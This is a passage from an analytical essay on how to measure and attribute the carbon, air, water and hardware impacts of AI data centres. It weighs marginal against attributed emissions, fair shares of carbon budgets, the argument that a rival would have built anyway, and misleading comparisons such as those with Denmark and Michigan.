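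But the result depends on what counts as one user. Suppose the air conditioners need 3 GW instead of 1. If they count as a single user, the data centre's share is still 450 tonnes. If they belong to three cities that count separately, the data centre and the three cities each get 675 tonnes. The data centre's share has risen by half, although nobody's power use has changed. Nothing about the grid determines whether air conditioning, or AI, is one user or several.

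The added emissions of a stated decision don't have this problem. In the 1 GW example, disconnecting either load alone would save 900 tonnes. The two savings sum to 1,800 tonnes, twice what the grid emits, because each assumes that the other load stays connected. *Catalyzing System-level Decarbonization* describes accounts that use marginal rates but still sum to the true total of 900 tonnes, because they assign 900 tonnes to each load and credit the clean plant with the 900 tonnes its output displaces.

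The defender is therefore right about the symmetry, but that doesn't make AI's added emissions any smaller. The data centre and the air conditioners each add 900 tonnes when the other is already running. Someone who wants to limit the data centre before the air conditioners has to show, on grounds other than the coal plant's output, that its computing is worth less than the cooling or that its owner could more easily get clean power.

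### Should newcomers count for more?

A customer's electricity use affects emissions by about the same amount whether the customer is new or existing. Shi and Yan also calculated how PJM's plants would respond if demand fell. In one hour of January 2025, a new customer drawing 100 MW would have added 66 tonnes, because a coal unit had only 47.5 MW to spare and a cleaner gas unit would have supplied the rest. An existing customer switching off 100 MW would have saved 96 tonnes, all from coal. Averaged over a month, though, the two effects never differed by more than 0.025 tonnes per megawatt-hour.

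Whether demand is new can matter for other reasons. A regulator can refuse an unbuilt data centre, or attach conditions to it, with far less disruption than disconnecting a town would cause. Existing customers have also arranged their lives around the supply they have. And utilities build power plants in response to growth, so a fast-growing load deserves attention early.

These reasons apply to every new user of electricity. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* lists industry, household appliances, electric vehicles, air conditioning and heat pumps as causes of growth alongside data centres. World demand rose by 3% in 2025, or about 830 TWh. Data centre demand rose by 17%, or about 70 TWh, which was roughly 8% of the total increase. A rule that attributed all new power-plant emissions to new users would count heavily against electric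 cars, which replace petrol, and would exempt a wasteful data centre that opened in 2015. There is good reason to examine new data centres before they connect, but their newness is a poor reason to hold them to stricter accounts for the rest of their lives.

### Too large a share of a limited budget

A carbon budget is the total amount that a country, or the world, can still emit and meet a climate target. Suppose ten users share a budget of 100 tonnes and each is entitled to ten. One user takes 30. If it had kept to ten, a second user would have taken the other 20, so the first user's extra 20 tonnes added nothing to total emissions. The other eight can still object that it took more than its share.

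This objection holds even when added emissions are zero, so not every environmental objection depends on added emissions. The objection about climate harm may still depend only on them, because the planet warms equally whichever user emits the extra 20 tonnes. If nobody else would have emitted them, the first user has added 20 tonnes, and both objections apply. This objection applies without the climate one only where someone else would have used the budget, for instance under a binding cap.

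Attributed emissions are the right measure for the complaint that AI takes more than its fair share of emissions, and no counterfactual is necessary. But the complaint does need a rule for who is entitled to what. The best reply for AI's defenders is that emissions budgets usually go to countries and, through them, to people, and AI is neither. Its emissions could count against the company that runs the servers or the customer who uses them.

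Ireland shows how much the rule matters. Data centres use 23% of the country's electricity, and its power plants emitted 5.7 million tonnes in 2025. The share attributed to data centres is about 1.3 million tonnes a year, or 6.6 million over five years, which is about 3.3% of the national carbon budget for 2026 to 2030. If every resident had an equal claim to that budget, the data centres would be using the shares of about 180,000 people. But many of their customers live in other countries, and a different rule could count the emissions against those countries' budgets.

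Critics seldom state a rule for what share of emissions is fair. The Center for Biological Diversity warns that data centres could take 44% of the American power sector's allowable emissions. The warning implies that 44% is too much, which is easy to accept, but doesn't include a fair figure. *Mitigation Duties* considers what states, corporations and cities owe when governments have failed to control climate change. If corporations have such duties, an AI company can't excuse a very large share just because no law has set a smaller one, but someone still has to argue for a particular figure.

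### "Someone else would have done it"

AI companies can say that if they don't build a data centre, a rival will. Rendall's *Carbon Leakage and the Argument from No Difference* explains that the philosopher Jonathan Glover called this reasoning "the argument from no difference". It is a weak excuse in ordinary life. A man who steals an unattended wallet can't defend himself by proving that the next passer-by would have taken it.

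Suppose two companies want the same site, and either would run a 1 GW gas-powered data centre there, emitting 400 tonnes of CO2 an hour. The first company gets the site. The second would otherwise have built the same thing, so the first has added nothing. The same would be true of the second company if it had won. Emissions are still 400 tonnes an hour higher than if neither had built, but neither company is responsible for the increase if each is judged separately by what it added.

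Someone who thinks only added emissions matter can answer by applying the test to the group. Together, the two companies, or the industry, add 400 tonnes an hour, and each company takes part in what the group does. This is close to Parfit's view that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a harmful set of acts. Harm still depends on added emissions, but a company can no longer clear itself merely by pointing to a rival. If both companies would have run on wind power that would otherwise go to waste, however, the group adds no emissions, and critics cannot fault either company on this ground.

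Rendall argues instead that rich countries should pay compensation for unjust enrichment. They enjoy benefits produced at the expense of the victims of climate change, even if their emissions don't leave those victims worse off than they would otherwise be. By the same reasoning, a company that profits from gas-powered computing might owe something even though a rival would have taken its place. But this argument still depends on the emissions that all emitters collectively add, because there has to be a harm to profit from.

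Critics rightly deny Google credit for solar panels that households would have bought anyway. To be consistent, they must also consider a company's defence that its emissions would have happened anyway if they complain that this particular company raised emissions by 400 tonnes an hour. That complaint, like Google's claim, is about what the company changed. Critics can ignore the defence if their complaint is that the company takes part in a harmful industry or profits from it.

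### Air, water, chips and secrecy

Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs of people nearby. If a data centre's owner offsets its CO2 by paying for a wind farm a thousand kilometres away, the neighbours still breathe the same nitrogen oxides. Their objection doesn't depend on carbon, but it does depend on how polluted the local air would be without the turbines. On-site turbines might add to pollution in one town while a coal plant in the next town runs less and pollutes less. A town that refuses a project may avoid a lot of pollution, even if the project moves elsewhere and the world's air is no cleaner. Nelder adds that utility regulators generally have no authority over power plants on a data centre's own site, which leaves residents with fewer places to object.

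Claims about water use also need a local baseline, and public arguments rarely include one. *UN calculates nation-sized environmental footprints for AI and data centers* (Borenstein, 2026) reports that generating electricity for the world's data centres consumed 4.5 trillion litres of water in 2025. That is about ten litres per kilowatt-hour. Coal and gas plants typically evaporate only a litre or two per kilowatt-hour, so the figure probably includes a lot of evaporation from hydropower reservoirs. Most of that evaporation would happen even without the data centres.

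UNRIC's *UN Scientists* compares the projected water footprint of data centres with the basic domestic needs of all 1.3 billion people in Sub-Saharan Africa. But saving water at a data centre in Virginia wouldn't supply anyone in Africa. Defenders make the opposite mistake. Willison quotes Masley's estimate that all American data centres consumed about 0.2% of the country's fresh water in 2023, but a national share doesn't measure the effect on a town whose only aquifer is running low. The useful comparison is with what would have happened in the same river basin without the data centre. A data centre that replaces an irrigated field might even reduce water use there.

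United Nations University's *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* points out that low-carbon electricity isn't automatically low in water or land use. A company could therefore cut its added emissions to zero and still do more environmental damage through its use of water or land.

Making the hardware adds emissions in the ordinary sense, but on a different grid. Kolasi notes that Taiwan's semiconductor industry is very carbon-intensive, and Schön and colleagues include mining and electronic waste among AI's environmental costs. The baseline here depends on what manufacturers would otherwise have made for other buyers. The IEA reports a shortage of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. If manufacturers make this memory instead of memory for phones, some of the mining and manufacturing would have happened without AI.

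The objection to secrecy is the only one of these that needs no baseline. If a company won't disclose how much power or water its site uses, the neighbours can't judge the project, whether the figures are good or bad. Philip Newell of the advocacy group Climate Action Against Disinformation said, "They're selling us hope while hiding the harms from us" (quoted in Borenstein and McDermott, 2026, *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution*). Schön and colleagues want independent verification to replace companies' own reports. In November 2026, at the COP31 climate talks, Turkey and the UN's telecommunications agency launched a voluntary pledge for more openness about power, water and emissions. Companies could meet this objection through disclosure, without closing any data centres, but most haven't disclosed enough to do so.

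### Small shares and fast growth

MIT Sloan puts data centres, including those for AI, at roughly 0.5% of the world's energy-related CO2 emissions. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) estimates that AI alone used about 0.5% of the world's electricity in 2025. Ending AI therefore wouldn't come close to stopping climate change, but a small share doesn't make its emissions acceptable. If it did, anyone could divide the world's emissions into 200 parts of 0.5% and excuse all of them.

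AI's small present share of emissions is also a poor guide to its future effect. A climate simulator that MIT helped develop projects 3.3°C of total warming by 2100, with AI directly contributing roughly 0.1°C. About 1.4°C of the total has already happened, so AI would account for about a twentieth of the warming still to come. That is about ten times its present 0.5% share of emissions, though the 0.1°C is a rounded figure from one model.

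The region chosen for comparison also matters. According to Our World in Data, data centres use about 1.5% of the world's electricity but more than a quarter of Virginia's. The global share is relevant to world emissions, while Virginia's share is relevant to which power plants the state keeps open.

Critics often prefer to cite AI's share of growth in electricity demand. Carbon Brief's *Five charts that put data centre energy use and emissions into context* reports that data centres will drive around a tenth of global growth to 2030. Energy Ireland reports a projection that they will drive around half of US growth to 2035. The CSO's figures put their share of Ireland's growth between 2015 and 2025 at about three-quarters. Shares of growth are more useful than shares of total demand for predicting what utilities will build.

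But data centres can account for a tenth of the growth in electricity demand without causing a tenth of the growth in emissions. The IEA expects world electricity demand to rise by 3.8% in 2027 while emissions from generating it stay flat. Data centres could still add emissions in that case, if emissions would have fallen without them.

### T-shirts, Denmark and Michigan

Comparisons with other products help people decide what to cut first. Willison cites Masley's estimate that making one T-shirt takes as much water as 1.3 million prompts. Someone with an hour to work on saving water should evidently think about clothes before chatbots. Belshaw dismisses such comparisons as "whataboutism", and is right that one industry's damage doesn't excuse another's. But that objection doesn't apply when the comparisons are used to set priorities, which is mostly how Masley uses them.

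Ratios between small numbers can make a trivial amount of energy look large. In *Is AI as Bad for the Environment as Everyone Thinks?* (Bateman and Masley, 2026), Masley says that a digital clock uses a million times as much power as an analogue watch, yet nobody should worry about buying one. The claim that a chatbot answer uses many times the energy of a web search is misleading in the same way unless the critic also gives the absolute amount. Some absolute amounts are also out of date. Masley reports that the researcher behind the claim that one prompt uses a bottle of water no longer accepts it, and that current models probably use about a thirtieth as much.

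Comparing a large total with a country's emissions makes it easier to picture, but countries vary enormously in size. Borenstein and McDermott report that 403 of the largest American data centres emitted more CO2 in a year than Denmark. Their source is the published version of the study by Guidi and colleagues, which puts the data centres' emissions at 25.7 million tonnes. This figure replaces the preprint's 45 million and implies about 0.31 tonnes per megawatt-hour, the rate that the fuel mix had suggested. It is also 1.7% of what the American power industry emits. Both comparisons are accurate, but the choice between them affects how large the total seems.

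Francesca Dominici, the study's senior author, also compared the total with the emissions of "an entire state like Michigan". That can't be right, because Michigan's roughly 10 million people emit around 150 million tonnes at the national average of about 15 tonnes each, which is six times the total.

The comparison with Denmark also leaves out how much emissions would fall if the data centres closed. They use 82 TWh a year. At short-run marginal rates of 0.4 to 0.6 tonnes per megawatt-hour, closing them would at first save 33 to 49 million tonnes a year, well above the 25.7 million tonnes attributed to them. The range is rough because a change this large would itself alter the marginal rate, but critics who quote the attributed figure may be understating their case.

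Comparisons with the past have a similar problem. The Sierra Club warns that data centres could return American power-sector emissions to their 2011 level by 2030. Even if its estimate of future gas plants were realistic, the comparison would show how much progress the country had lost rather than the emissions data centres had added.

### Promised benefits

Al Gore defended AI in an Associated Press interview by saying Nicholas Stern had predicted it would cut greenhouse gas emissions by 6% to 9% by 2030. If he meant the study by Stern and colleagues, the correct date is 2035, and the study estimated a potential saving, not a likely one. Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, took the opposite view at COP31, saying, "Claims about future emissions savings cannot excuse rising pollution now".

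A well-supported forecast of savings should count for something, as it does for a wind farm, whose construction causes emissions before it generates any power, though Stiell is right about savings that may never arrive. Timing still matters, because if AI adds a tonne today and avoids one in 2041, the totals cancel but the world is slightly warmer for the fifteen years between. As Sterman said, "Greenland and Antarctica aren't going to magically re-freeze". His group also found that a larger economy could matter more for warming than AI's own electricity use. Without stronger climate policy, expected warming in 2100 would rise from 3.3°C to 3.6°C if AI eventually raised world output by 25%.

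AI's benefits needn't concern the climate. Nelder thinks the real question is whether they justify decades of additional emissions, and Schön and colleagues propose a formal test of proportionality before companies release models or build large sites. Such a test must weigh the benefits against added emissions. If each tonne of CO2 does $200 of damage, the 100 MW data centre that adds 280,320 tonnes a year does about $56 million of climate damage annually. Its computing may well be worth more than that to its customers, but they aren't the people who lose crops or homes to a warmer climate. If the benefit exceeds the damage, the owner could afford to compensate those people but may not have done so.
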